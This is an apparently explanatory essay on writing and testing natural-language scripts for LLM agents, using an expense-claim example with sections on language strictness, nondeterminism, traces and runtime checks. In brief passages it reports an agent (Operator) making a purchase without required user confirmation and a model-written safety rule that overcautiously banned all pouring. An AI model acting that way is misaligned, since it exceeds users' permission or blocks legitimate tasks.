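| List of finished items | repeated work after an interruption | the list can be wrong or out of date |
| Fresh context for each item | values and mistakes carried over from earlier claims | the model can't compare claims with one another |

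If the host program keeps the count, it can give the model one claim at a time, and the model never has to determine whether any are left. This is the best protection against an early stop, provided the code is correct. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes host programs that were supposed to stop once an agent no longer changed any files. They compared the files with a copy from the beginning of the run, so after the first change the check always found a difference and could never stop the loop. The same bug affected six programs, but once someone finds such a bug, a single correction can fix it for every later run.

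A list of finished items lets an agent resume after a crash, but the timing of updates matters. If the agent pays claim A and crashes before listing it, it will pay A again when it resumes, and if it lists A first and crashes before paying, it will never pay A. The host program can instead record "payment started" and later "payment confirmed". If the agent crashes between these entries, it should check whether the payment arrived before it tries again. *Work Agents* (2026) recommends such a check for interrupted work in general.

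Looking up whether a payment was made isn't always enough, because it may still be on its way. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, even a perfect check of the current state left duplicates in 18 or 19 percent of runs with faults for the three models above. A hypothetical check that could also detect requests still on their way left them in 12 percent. The payment system therefore also has to refuse a second request with the same identifier. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) warns against relying only on identifiers from the model, because it may invent a new one for the retry, and warns that detecting duplicates by their content can block legitimate actions. For example, an employee may have taken two taxis for 20 each on the same day. The host program can use the row number as the identifier, because it stays the same on a retry but differs between the two taxi rides.

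With a fresh context, each conversation contains only the rules and one claim. Sinha and colleagues tested a milder version that kept only the most recent turns. Accuracy over long runs improved as they kept fewer turns, because the context contained fewer of the model's earlier mistakes. Dropping earlier turns works for a running total, since the next addition needs only the current total and one new number. It works less well if the script must find duplicate claims or apply a monthly limit, because the model needs information from earlier claims. The host program can supply this information, for example as a short table of the employee's previous claims.

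The expense script can use all three. The host program goes through the rows, starts a fresh conversation for each one and records the outcome under its row number. After a correct run, the record contains five entries, and the program can calculate the total from the approved ones.

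## Choosing between a loose language and a strict one

A strict language such as Python rejects a line whose indentation fits no block, while a loose one leaves the model to guess where the line belongs. Tian and colleagues made Semantic Task Program loose, partly because they think novices and language models may both struggle with *static typing*. Static typing gives every variable a fixed type, and a checker rejects the program before it runs if a line uses a value of the wrong type.

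They didn't test this idea, which combines several claims that could be true or false independently. Novices might read loose scripts easily but write them badly. Models might write typed programs well even if novices don't. A language that is easier to write may also lack the checks that would catch mistakes.

### Reading a script and predicting its result

A manager who has never programmed can read the expense script and recognize the company's policy in it, but may still miss the script's errors. In 1963 H. J. Gawlik made it an aim of MIRFAC, a compiler for programs in plain English and standard mathematical notation, that someone who understood the problem but knew nothing about programming could check the program. Edsger Dijkstra objected in a letter, *Some Comments on the Aims of MIRFAC*, that such a reader could check the program but would not find the errors. Conversation trains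 people to work out what the other person means and overlook the nonsense, he argued, so the reader would probably be satisfied on recognizing the problem.

Dijkstra offered no experiment, but anyone can try one with line 4, "if the amount is over 100 and there is no receipt or the claim is late". The line sounds right to someone who already knows the policy, but the same person may hesitate when asked what happens to claim D, a late claim for 80. The script gives no answer for claim E, which has no amount. Someone who can predict the outcome for all five claims has understood the script, but someone who only says it looks right may just have recognized the subject.

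A script's behavior is also harder to predict in a loose language. Python has a fixed rule for combining "and" and "or", so a reader who knows the rule can work out what happens to claim D. With a natural-language script, the reader has to predict how a model will interpret the line, and the model may interpret it differently from one run to the next.

*An Empirical Investigation into Programming Language Syntax* (Stefik and Siebert, 2013) found that how clear a notation looks is a poor guide to how well people can use it. Stefik and Siebert showed people short pieces of code in nine languages, explained in English what each piece should do, and asked them to rate how intuitive it was from 0 to 10. Non-programmers gave the highest average rating, 5.53, to Quorum, a language that Stefik's team was designing, and the second highest, 4.99, to Java. But when other novices tried to write programs,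 those using Java did not do measurably better than those using a language with random symbols for keywords.

People also rated C++ code about half a point higher for each year of experience they had with C++, so a programmer who finds a notation natural may just be used to it.

### What novices get wrong when they write

In the larger of their two writing trials, Stefik and Siebert randomly assigned 72 students who had never programmed to one of six languages. The students received sample programs with a description of what each one did, but no line-by-line explanation. They then had six minutes for each of six small tasks, such as changing a text if a number is greater than 100. The researchers scored how much of each student's program was correct. One of the languages, Randomo, was a control that had Quorum's structure but mostly random symbols for its keywords.

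| Language | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Ruby | 55.8 |
| Python | 52.8 |
| Quorum | 50.8 |
| Perl | 42.9 |
| Java | 39.6 |
| Randomo | 34.4 |

Ruby, Python and Quorum did significantly better than Randomo, while Perl and Java did not. Among the five real languages, only the gap between Ruby and Java was statistically significant, so the table doesn't show whether Python is easier than Quorum.

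The results for single words are more useful to someone designing a script language. Novices used Quorum's `repeat` correctly 58 percent of the time, but Ruby's `for` only about 18 percent. 67 percent correctly used Quorum's single equals sign to test whether two values are equal. Only one of the 48 students using Java, Perl, Python or Ruby correctly used the double sign those languages require.

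However, Stefik and Siebert conclude that adding words to make code look more like English doesn't necessarily help novices. Quorum required the word `then` after a condition, as in "if it rains then take an umbrella". Where novices did best, 67 percent placed `then` correctly, but only 8 percent did after an `else`.

These results support Tian and colleagues on one point. A language model can follow a script despite a missing `then` or a single equals sign, so writing scripts in natural language removes a large class of errors that stop beginners. Stefik and Siebert cite a study of 330 students learning Java, in which even the top quarter submitted code that didn't compile about half the time.

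But a novice who no longer gets error messages may still write the wrong instructions. The people who described PacMan for Pane and Myers left out what should happen when a condition is false. They could also leave this out in Semantic Task Program or Java, since both accept an `if` without an `else`.

### Undeclared types can still be checked

The trials also offer some support for the claim about types. Novices put *type annotations*, the words that declare a variable to be a number or text, in the right place only about half the time. But Stefik and Siebert reject the conclusion that dynamic typing is better for beginners, because leaving out the annotations would have raised scores only slightly, and some dynamically typed languages have other symbols that novices find difficult. In Perl, for example, novices' accuracy with the `$` sign before a variable name ranged from 0 to 85 percent.

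They also cite 2012 experiments by Kleinschmager, Mayer and their colleagues in which static typing made programmers faster. They say research by Hanenberg and others had largely settled the question in favour of static typing for experienced programmers. A beginner who stays with a language might therefore benefit later from static typing, even if it makes the start a little harder.

Quorum avoids most of that difficulty. From version 1.7, its compiler works out most types inside a function, so the writer declares them only in the function's heading. The compiler still checks every type before the run. Semantic Task Program drops both the annotations and the check, but novices' trouble with annotations is a reason to drop only the annotations.

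Stefik and Siebert's trials used tiny programs and sessions of about two hours, and nobody in them wrote instructions for a language model. The results show which parts of a fixed grammar cause trouble, but not how often a novice's free-form English leads an agent to do the wrong thing.

### The 2.5 percent of faulty scripts

In AgentProg, a model writes the scripts. Tian and colleagues report that only 2.5 percent of its scripts for AndroidWorld were faulty, which would be about three scripts if it wrote one for each of the 116 tasks. They counted a script as faulty if it divided the task wrongly, left out steps or made false assumptions about an app, and the agent couldn't recover from the error during the run.

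The last condition makes the figure look better. The script for the maze, which ignored the obstacles, doesn't count as faulty because the agent found another way to the goal. The figure also tends to be lower when scripts specify little. Tian and colleagues attribute the result to scripts that name the main actions and leave the agent to work out the details during the run. "Add a new contact" can hardly be wrong as a plan, but the agent can still press the wrong button.

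AgentProg failed 22 percent of the AndroidWorld tasks. Even if every faulty script caused a failure, about nine in ten failures had some other cause. The 2.5 percent therefore shows that the model could plan these tasks, but it is a poor measure of how often a finished script produces the right result.

### Programs that compile and still misbehave

*AgentScript-Eval* (2026) tested models on a stricter language, Salesforce's Agent Script, in which actions declare the types of their inputs and outputs. In 30 of its 100 tasks, the model writes an agent from a description. In another 40 it repairs one that doesn't compile, and in the remaining 30 it improves one that runs but behaves badly. Each program that compiles then goes through scripted conversations, typically five per task. It passes only if the agent takes the expected actions, stores the right values and gives an acceptable reply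 in every conversation.

| Model and setup | Compiled (%) | Passed all tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, one attempt | 38 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5, one attempt | 38 | 20 |
| Gemma-4 31B, one attempt | 48 | 15 |
| GPT-5 mini, one attempt | 32 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, one attempt | 21 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one attempt after two examples | 60 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as a coding agent | 64 | 33 |
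| The same agent with a long guide to the language | 86 | 14 |
| The same agent with the guide rewritten | 98 | 37 |

With the rewritten guide, 98 programs compiled, but 61 of them failed at least one test. The coding agent could run its drafts against the tests used to score it. Writing an agent from scratch was by far the hardest task. No model managed it in one attempt without examples, and the best setup solved five of the 30 tasks.

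*AgentScript-Eval* gives two reasons why so many valid programs go wrong. Some settings have names that read like ordinary English but change what the agent does. `require_user_confirmation` makes the agent stop and ask the user, even before a harmless lookup. It is also easy to store an action's outputs in the wrong variables. If two outputs are both text, swapping them doesn't stop the program from compiling.

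The models' unfamiliarity with Agent Script may explain much of the difference between these scores and their results in Python, so the scores don't show that types cause the failures. Agent Script is absent from public code collections, according to the paper, and the one-attempt prompts contained no example of its syntax except where marked in the table. The paper also reports that leading models get more than 90 percent of short Python functions right on standard tests, though writing a whole agent is harder than writing a short function.

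The wording of the guide mattered too. The rewritten version had about the same total word count, but its main page was 44 percent shorter and referred the agent to other pages for details. The agent passed 37 tasks with the rewritten guide, up from 14 with the original. It passed 33 with no guide, so the benefit of having a guide is less certain than the harm from a bad one.

The 2.5 percent from AgentProg is not comparable to the 63 percent of tasks that failed in the best setup in *AgentScript-Eval*. Tian and colleagues judged plans and did not count mistakes that the agent later repaired. *AgentScript-Eval* ran the programs and counted a task as failed if one conversation failed. Testing whether models struggle with static types would require giving the same models the same tasks in two versions of one language, with and without types, which neither paper did.

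A compiler's error messages can help a model improve its program. When Opus could compile, run and revise its drafts, the number of programs that compiled rose from 38 to 64, and the number that passed rose from 25 to 33. But Opus also received the test results, so the error messages may explain only part of the improvement. The paper describes the coding agents' scores both as the result of the final draft and as the best result along the way. If the second description is correct, the scores somewhat overstate the agents' performance.

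### What a checker finds in the expense script

Suppose a programmer rewrites the expense script in a typed language and makes one mistake. A checker finds only some kinds of mistakes before any claim comes in. The last column applies if the run goes ahead and everything else works.

| Mistake | Found before the run? | Total |
|---|---|---|
| {totl} instead of {total} in line 8 | yes, nothing defines the name | 0 |
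| Compares "1,200" as text with the number 100 | yes, the types differ | 1,395, if the comparison counts as false |
| Has no branch for a missing amount | yes, if the type allows for one | 195, with E approved |
| Uses a limit of 1,000 instead of 100 | no | 195 |
| Applies lateness only to claims over 100 | no | 275 |
| Swaps the columns for receipt and lateness | no, if both hold true or false | 100 |
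| Adds every claim to the total | no | 1,475 |

The missing amount in claim E is the best argument for types in this script. If the programmer declares that `to_number` may return nothing, a type checker rejects `amount > 100` until the code handles that case, so the programmer has to decide what should happen to the claim. Without the checker, Python would stop with an error at claim E after approving A and B.

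The wrong limit is the most worrying mistake. The checker accepts 1,000 because it is a number, and the total for these five rows is still right because claim C is also over 1,000. The company would notice only after the script had approved a claim for, say, 500 without a receipt. A checker can find this mistake only if someone also states the policy in a form that it can compare with the program.

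A loose script can have some of these checks too. Semantic Task Program puts variables in braces, so a few lines of ordinary code can look for names that appear only once:

```
import re
from collections import Counter

names = re.findall(r"\{([^}.']+)", script)
for name, count in Counter(names).items():
    if count == 1:
        print("appears only once:", name)
```

With {totl} in line 8, this prints "appears only once: totl". It also reports values that the script stores but never uses, which are often mistakes. Unlike the checks in OpenProse, it doesn't depend on a model to detect the problem.

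*A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (Burke, 2026) takes this further with notlob, a language that mixes English explanations with code. Its checker also covers references in the English text. It reports missing imports and unused references as errors, and names that differ by one or two characters as possible typos. Burke hasn't yet tested whether this helps people or models write better programs, but the design shows that a language can combine free text with automatic checks.

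### Dijkstra's case for formal notation

*On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (Dijkstra, 1979) describes how almost any slip in early machine code produced another valid program and therefore a wrong answer. Later languages rejected many slips with an error message, which Dijkstra saw as great progress. He complained that some people still confused ease of programming with "the ease of making undetected mistakes". Mistakes in a natural-language script can also easily go undetected, because the model will run almost anything.

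He also doubted that English would save its users work, because the machine would take over part of the job but people would have to do more to communicate with it. For example, the expense script's author doesn't need to learn how Python groups "and" and "or", but does need to find out how the model grouped them, perhaps again after each model update.

His main argument is that formal notation is a privilege, not a burden. A formal text has to satisfy only a few simple rules, which exclude all sorts of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language. Algebraic symbols, he wrote, let schoolchildren do what once took a genius. He argued that people find their own language natural largely because they can easily use it to say things "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

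Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in English would be as difficult to make as to use. They did prove difficult to make, taking more than forty years to arrive, but how difficult they are to use is still an open question.

One reply is that people rarely start with a precise idea of what they want. The blog post *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding* accepts Dijkstra's case for formal notation in operating systems and compilers. But it argues that the specification for ordinary business software is in English anyway, and that people discover what counts as correct while they build the software and try it out. Claim E, for example, may be the first sign that the company has no rule for missing amounts. However, the post is about people who use a model to write software and then look at the result, and nobody is there to look when a script approves claims overnight. Some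 parts of the job also have a precise answer from the start, such as the sum of the approved amounts.

Another reply is that language models resolve much of the ambiguity from context. In his own letter about MIRFAC, Dijkstra wrote that a human servant is useful because his "disobedience" lets him do what his master meant instead of the nonsense he was told. He also described the risk that the servant does something nobody intended. Language models now bring the same benefit and risk. They can recognize "missed the deadline" as late, but Yang, Shi and colleagues found that they often miss requirements that the author left unstated.

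Programs in strict languages can also be wrong, as the wrong limit and the 61 failures in *AgentScript-Eval* show. Dijkstra acknowledged that the machine behind a formal language is perfectly capable of carrying out nonsensical instructions. His argument holds for mistakes that break a rule of the language. For mistakes of policy, strictness only ensures that the program makes the same mistake every time, which makes the mistake easier to correct.

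### A strict structure with English parts

A language can also be strict about the order of the steps and loose about their content. Scotti, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models*, argue for a formal scripting language around calls to a model. They point out that adding examples to a prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning only makes errors less likely, while a formal structure can rule some of them out. They give no measurements to support the proposal.

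Huang, Nan and colleagues (2023) tested a system of this kind in *ANPL*. The user writes the loops, conditions and connections between steps in Python-like code and describes the individual steps in English. A model then translates each description into code but cannot change the structure the user wrote. If one step is wrong, the user can reword its description, split it into smaller steps or give an example of the correct result, without affecting the rest.

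In the ANPL study, 19 Python programmers spent 440 hours on 400 puzzles, each of which required them to work out a rule from a few examples and write a program that applied it. They solved 75.0 percent with ANPL and 58.4 percent using GPT-3.5, the underlying model, directly. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current model would need less help. The researchers also chose people who could operate the system, so the result doesn't show that a manager could write the structure. It does suggest that exact control over the structure is worth the effort for people who can program.

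### How strict a script should be

The choice depends mostly on how much harm an error could do. A badly worded message to the manager may lead only to a question, but the company may lose 1,200 if the agent approves claim C. The part of a script that decides about money should therefore have types, fixed rules and a check before the run, even if the rest stays loose.

It also matters whether someone can undo the action. Instructions for writing a draft can stay loose because a person can correct the draft before sending it. Before a payment, ordinary code can check the claim again and block any amount over 100 without a receipt, whatever the model decided earlier. A small strict check at that point can help more than making the whole script strict.

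The choice depends partly on who will maintain the script. A manager can change "over 100" to "over 150" in an English script without help, but may not foresee every effect of a larger change. With a strict script, the manager may need a programmer or a model. In *AgentScript-Eval*, the best setup repaired only 45 percent of the broken programs, so relying on a model to maintain a script in an unusual strict language is risky. Python is safer because models know it much better. The programmer can also keep the limit in a settings file, where the manager can change it without touching the code.

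The number of runs determines how much a rare misreading matters. If the model misreads one claim in a thousand, a company that handles five claims a month can expect one error in about 17 years, and writing a strict version may cost more than the error. At 5,000 claims a month, it can expect five errors every month. A loose script is usually enough for a job that someone runs once and watches, such as sorting a folder of old receipts, provided the agent works on a copy of the folder.

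## Testing a script and detecting misreadings

Before a company lets a script approve claims overnight, it should run the script on claims whose correct outcome it already knows. The five rows of the expense table are a start, but they miss some errors, such as a limit of 1,000 instead of 100.

### Asking the model how it reads the script

The easiest test takes one prompt. The author gives the model the script and a list of invented claims, and asks it to fill in a table with the outcome of each claim without acting on any of them.

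A prose summary works less well than a table because it can repeat the script's ambiguity. "Refers claims over 100 with no receipt or late claims" is no clearer than line 4. In a table, the model has to enter either "approve" or "ask the manager" for a late claim of 80 with a receipt. If it enters "approve", the author has found the misreading that produced the total of 275 before the agent has paid anyone.

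Even if the whole table is right, the model may read the script differently during a run, because nothing makes it follow the table. It sees the full script and all the invented claims when it fills in the table, but during a run it may receive only one line, one claim and the history of earlier steps. Wu and colleagues showed with their two compilers that the way a system presents a program to the model can change the result.

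A model's explanation of its own behaviour is also unreliable evidence. For *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 developers who write programs around prompts. Five asked the model to explain itself and found this helpful, but the researchers cite work showing that such explanations don't accurately reflect the model's reasoning.

### Twelve cases for line 4

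The next step is to run the script on claims near the limit. Amounts of 99, 100 and 101, each with and without a receipt and each on time and late, make 12 cases. The author wants these outcomes:

| Amount | On time, receipt | On time, no receipt | Late, receipt | Late, no receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | approve | approve | ask | ask |
| 100 | approve | approve | ask | ask |
| 101 | approve | ask | ask | ask |

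Different misreadings fail in different cells:

| Misreading | Cases with a wrong outcome |
|---|---|
| "Over 100" includes 100 | 100, on time, no receipt |
| Lateness matters only over 100 | all four late claims for 99 or 100 |
| Looks for a receipt instead of a missing one | both claims for 101 that are on time |
| Limit of 1,000 instead of 100 | 101, on time, no receipt |

The author should first run each case separately to test the condition, then put all 12 in one table to test the loop. The total for that table should be 499. If the amounts can include cents, 100.50 is worth adding, because an agent might round it down to 100.

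### Damaged values, new wording and a reference program

Other test cases contain values the script doesn't cover, such as an empty amount, "N/A", "€80", "1.200", or "missed the deadline" in the lateness column. The author should write down the right outcome for each case before the run, because many wrong results look reasonable afterwards.

Changes that shouldn't matter are worth testing too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with tools that time out or return malformed replies, with reordered data fields, and with dates in another format. For the expense script, a tester could move the "Amount" column to the end or replace "yes" with "true".

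The tester can also reword the instructions. These two versions of line 4 both express what the author means:

```
if the claim is late, or if it is over 100 and has no receipt:
if a claim over 100 has no receipt, or if any claim is late:
```

If rewording an instruction without changing its meaning changes the outcome, at least one of the wordings is unclear to the model. Replacing "over 100" with "100 or more" would not be a fair test, because it changes the rule to include exactly 100.

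Rabanser and colleagues score this by dividing the accuracy with the new wording by the accuracy with the original and capping the result at 1. If accuracy falls from 90 to 81 percent, the score is 0.9. But the score can be 1 even when different cases fail. If the original wording fails only for the claim of exactly 100 and the new one fails only for a late claim of 99, both get 11 of 12 cases right, so it is better to compare the outcomes case by case.

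For exact rules, a programmer can write a small reference program and compare its answers with the agent's:

```
def expected(amount, has_receipt, late):
    if late or (amount > 100 and not has_receipt):
        return "ask"
    return "approve"
```

Here `has_receipt` and `late` must be true or false, not text. With this function, a tester can check thousands of combinations instead of 12. The author should still compare the function with the table of outcomes by hand. If a model writes the function from the script, it may group "and" and "or" in the same wrong way as the agent, and both would give the same wrong answer.

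If the function covers the whole decision, the company might as well use it to decide. A reference program is more useful when part of the decision needs judgement, such as when employees explain in their own words when they submitted a claim. The author can then label the claims in some sample explanations as late or on time and pass those labels to the function.

### Why two runs can differ

A script that passes every case once may fail one of them the next time. Software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, which it calculates from a score for every possible token. A setting called *temperature*, *T*, determines how much the highest score dominates. If token *i* has the score *zᵢ*, its probability is

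*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example in which four tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The first token has a probability of 45 percent at a temperature of 2, 64 percent at 1 and 87 percent at 0.5. A different token may only change the wording in a chat, but in an agent it can change "ask" to "approve", and every later step then starts from a different situation.

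At a temperature of zero, software normally picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling at random. The same prompt should then produce the same text every time, but often it doesn't. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a Qwen3 model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

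The cause is rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch affects the order in which it adds numbers for each request. If two tokens have almost the same score, the number of other people using the server can determine which one scores higher.

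Factors other than batching can also change a model's answer to the same request. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested requests one at a time and found that answers could change when the server reused stored work from earlier text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that answers also varied with the type and number of graphics processors. Reasoning models were especially sensitive, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites studies that found variation in final answers and generated code, not only in wording.

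A company that runs the model on its own servers can avoid the batching problem by using software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. It also makes the model run slower, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the average slowdown at about 34 percent. Users of a commercial service usually don't have this choice. Some services accept a *seed*, a number that makes the random draws repeatable, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found occasional differences in thousands of OpenAI completions with fixed seeds.

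The data can also change between runs. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing or replaying everything the agent reads during a test. For the expense script, this means a saved copy of the table, a fixed date and a stand-in for the manager that only records messages. The stand-in also keeps hundreds of questions about invented claims from reaching the real manager.

### What 300 clean runs show

Because runs differ, each case needs several. Suppose the tester runs each of the 12 cases 25 times, 300 runs in all, and none fails. The failure rate could still be above zero. If each run fails with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one at which this chance is 5 percent:

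*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 25, for a single case | 11.3% |
| 300, for all 12 cases together | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same bounds for the last two rows. The 1 percent bound applies to the average error rate over the 12 cases, so the rate for a single case can be much higher. If the agent wrongly approved the late claim for 99 in 11 percent of runs and made no other mistakes, the average would be below 1 percent, and there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that all 300 runs succeed. To lower the bound to 1 percent for each case, the tester would need 299 runs per case without a mistake, or 3,588 in total. It makes sense to use most of the runs on the cases where a mistake would be serious.

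The bound also doesn't predict the error rate on real claims, because half of the test claims are late and a third are for exactly 100, a mix that would be unusual at any company. At 5,000 claims a month, an error rate of 1 percent would mean 50 wrong decisions.

Repeated runs are useful only if they can differ. If the host program stores the first answer and returns it 24 more times, the tester has only one run. At temperature zero, most runs are nearly identical, so changing the employee's name or the order of the rows may reveal more than another repetition. If the author rewords line 4 after a failure, the earlier runs no longer count because they tested a different script.

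How often a case fails can help find the cause. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency for each case as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of successful runs. A case that succeeds in 20 of 25 runs scores 0.36, while one that always fails or always succeeds scores 1. Constant failure suggests that the model consistently misreads the script or that the code has a bug. If a case fails only occasionally, that suggests two readings are almost equally plausible, and clearer wording may fix the problem.

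### Reading a trace

To find where a run went wrong, the tester needs a *trace*, a stored record of its steps. Hydari and Iqbal advise logging the text that the model received, its output, each tool call and its result, any retries and every change of state, because the final answer often hides where two runs diverged. For a script, the most useful entries are:

- every value that a line writes, with its type
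- the text of every condition, with the result of each test in it
- the line that runs next
- every action, with the confirmation that it worked
- the versions of the script and the model

The constructed trace below covers claim D in a run that ended with a total of 275.

```
script version 3, model version 2026-11
line 3  write {claim}: D, amount "80" (text), receipt "yes" (text),
                       submitted "late" (text)
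line 4  condition: "the amount is over 100 and there is no receipt
                    or the claim is late"
        amount over 100?  no   (80, number)
        no receipt?       no
        claim late?       yes
        whole condition:  false      next: line 7
line 7  approve D: confirmed
line 8  write {total}: 195 -> 275 (number)
```

The lines are easiest to read from the bottom up. In line 8, the agent added 80 to a total that was correct until then, so the mistake concerns claim D. The agent approved D in line 7 because line 4 came out false. It correctly converted the amount and identified the claim as late, so the mistake is in how it combined those facts.

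The result for one claim doesn't prove that the agent grouped the tests wrongly, since it could have made a random slip. But if, across the 12 cases, the agent also approves all four late claims for 99 or 100 and refers the late claims for 101, it is almost certainly applying the lateness test only to large claims.

The host program, not the model, should write the trace, but the script can also include instructions to record evidence. Pan and colleagues advise against phrases such as "be careful", which don't define any observable behaviour, and prefer instructions that a reader can check afterwards. In the expense script, "record whether the claim is late before deciding" would leave an entry in the trace. Adding this line also changes the prompt, so the tester should include it during testing and use the same version for real claims.

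### How developers look for the cause

In ordinary code, a programmer can often trace a fault to one line. The 20 developers whom Liang and colleagues interviewed had no debugging tools for their prompts and weren't sure which part of a prompt had caused a wrong output. They relied on what the researchers call "shotgun debugging", trying one change after another to see what helped. Eleven of them weren't always confident that they understood how the model would behave, although the group had a median of 8.5 years of programming experience.

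The developers' beliefs also contradicted one another. Nine put examples in their prompts to get better results, while three thought the model copied examples too closely. One developer wanted shorter explanations of code and had already told the model to write for a sixth grader. Adding that sixth graders don't like reading made the explanations shorter, and the developer didn't know why.

Developers often respond to a wrong output by adding a rule for it. The script then fits the outputs the developer happened to see, and the new rule may break a case that used to work. With a fixed set of cases, the developer can change one line at a time and rerun them all after each change. Testing on a few cases held back until the end shows whether the script has improved in general or only on the cases the developer was trying to fix.

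The study was small, and the researchers recruited some participants through their own networks. It shows what can go wrong when people debug prompts, but not how common each problem is.

### Checks during a run

No set of tests covers every claim, so the host program should also check the agent's decisions as it works. An *assertion* is a statement in code that must be true for the run to continue. For the expense script, the program could check these before each approval:

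```
assert late == "no"
assert amount is not None
assert amount <= 100 or receipt == "yes"
```

The first one would stop the approval of claim D in the trace above, but not if the model had wrongly recorded D as on time. After the loop, the program can check that every row has exactly one outcome and that {total} equals the sum of the approved amounts. Python ignores `assert` in optimized mode, so a program that pays out money should use an ordinary `if` that raises an error.

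An irreversible action may also need confirmation from a person, and the code, not the model, should enforce this. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the required user confirmation.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such checks, which has nothing to do with the workflow language AgentSPEX. A rule names the event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response. The response can be to stop, ask the user, run a set action or have the model reconsider. The expense policy could look like this:

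```
rule @late_claim
trigger approve
check is_late
enforce user_inspection
end

rule @missing_receipt
trigger approve
check amount_over_100
      has_no_receipt
enforce user_inspection
end
```

A rule applies only when all its conditions hold, so the "or" in line 4 becomes a second rule, and nobody has to guess how to group the conditions. A programmer still has to write a function for each condition, such as `is_late`.

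Wang, Poskitt and Sun report that rules they wrote by hand stopped over 90 percent of unsafe code runs, but flagged only 3 of the 25 runs that risked side-channel leaks. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged runs to be false alarms and let them continue. In a test with household robots, the rules prevented every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Checking a rule took a few milliseconds.

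Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a now outdated model, were less reliable. They caught 87 percent of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For the robots, the paper reports that 96 percent of interventions were justified (precision) and that the rules caught 71 percent of hazards (recall). It also describes the 96 percent as the share of risky cases stopped, which doesn't fit the 71 percent recall.

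Some of the failures were misreadings of English. Given a guideline against pouring liquids where it would be unsafe, the model banned all pouring, even for watering plants. It applied a speed limit only to the fast lane. A rule to protect sensitive files covered only files like those in its examples. If a model writes the check for line 4, it may misread the line in the same way as the agent, so the check needs the same 12 cases as the script.

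### Checks from instruction files

Many software projects already have a file of English instructions for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that turns these instructions into checks:

1. It splits the file into separate instructions and keeps their headings, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests.
2. A model rewrites each instruction so that it makes sense on its own.
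3. A model writes a check in Python for each one, or a set of review questions if the instruction needs judgement.
4. While the agent works, the system blocks forbidden commands and reports other violations, so that the agent can correct them.

Sharma tested this on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 projects, with 788 checks. The table compares it with an agent that only had the instructions in its prompt and with one whose work a second model reviewed.

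| Setup | No violations at the end (%) | Bugs fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| Review by a second model | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| ContextCov | 88.3 | 57.3 |

The remaining violations with ContextCov all concerned the code itself, such as its style, and none involved forbidden commands or project structure. But the comparison favours ContextCov, because Sharma counted violations with the same checks that the ContextCov agent had to satisfy. People reviewed 384 of the violations the checks had found in existing code and agreed with 83 percent, so about one in six was a false alarm. The review didn't measure how many violations the checks miss, because it covered only flagged code.

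ContextCov deliberately interprets unclear instructions strictly. For example, it treats "Use pnpm", an instruction to use a particular package installer, as a ban on three competing tools throughout the project. Sharma argues that a false alarm at least prompts someone to clarify the instruction. A strict interpretation of an expense-claim script would send more claims to the manager, which costs less than paying claims that should be rejected.

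The generated checks also show the script's author how a model understood an instruction. Unlike a table in a chat, they are code, and the same code runs every time. In Sharma's tests, though, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the checks and GPT-5.2 did the work, so the checks showed only how Claude had read the instructions. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) instead check the agent's own code, rejecting programs with type errors before they run and returning the errors to the model.

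### After a model update

A script's behaviour can change even when nobody has edited it. Yang, Shi and colleagues found that an update made GPT-4o less likely to meet requirements that the prompt didn't state. Liang and colleagues describe prompts as closely fitted to the model the developer used. One of their participants had a prompt that worked almost perfectly with GPT-4 but struggled to get it to work on a smaller model.

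A newer model isn't necessarily more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Even the same model can behave differently after a change to the software that runs it. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which such changes alone moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

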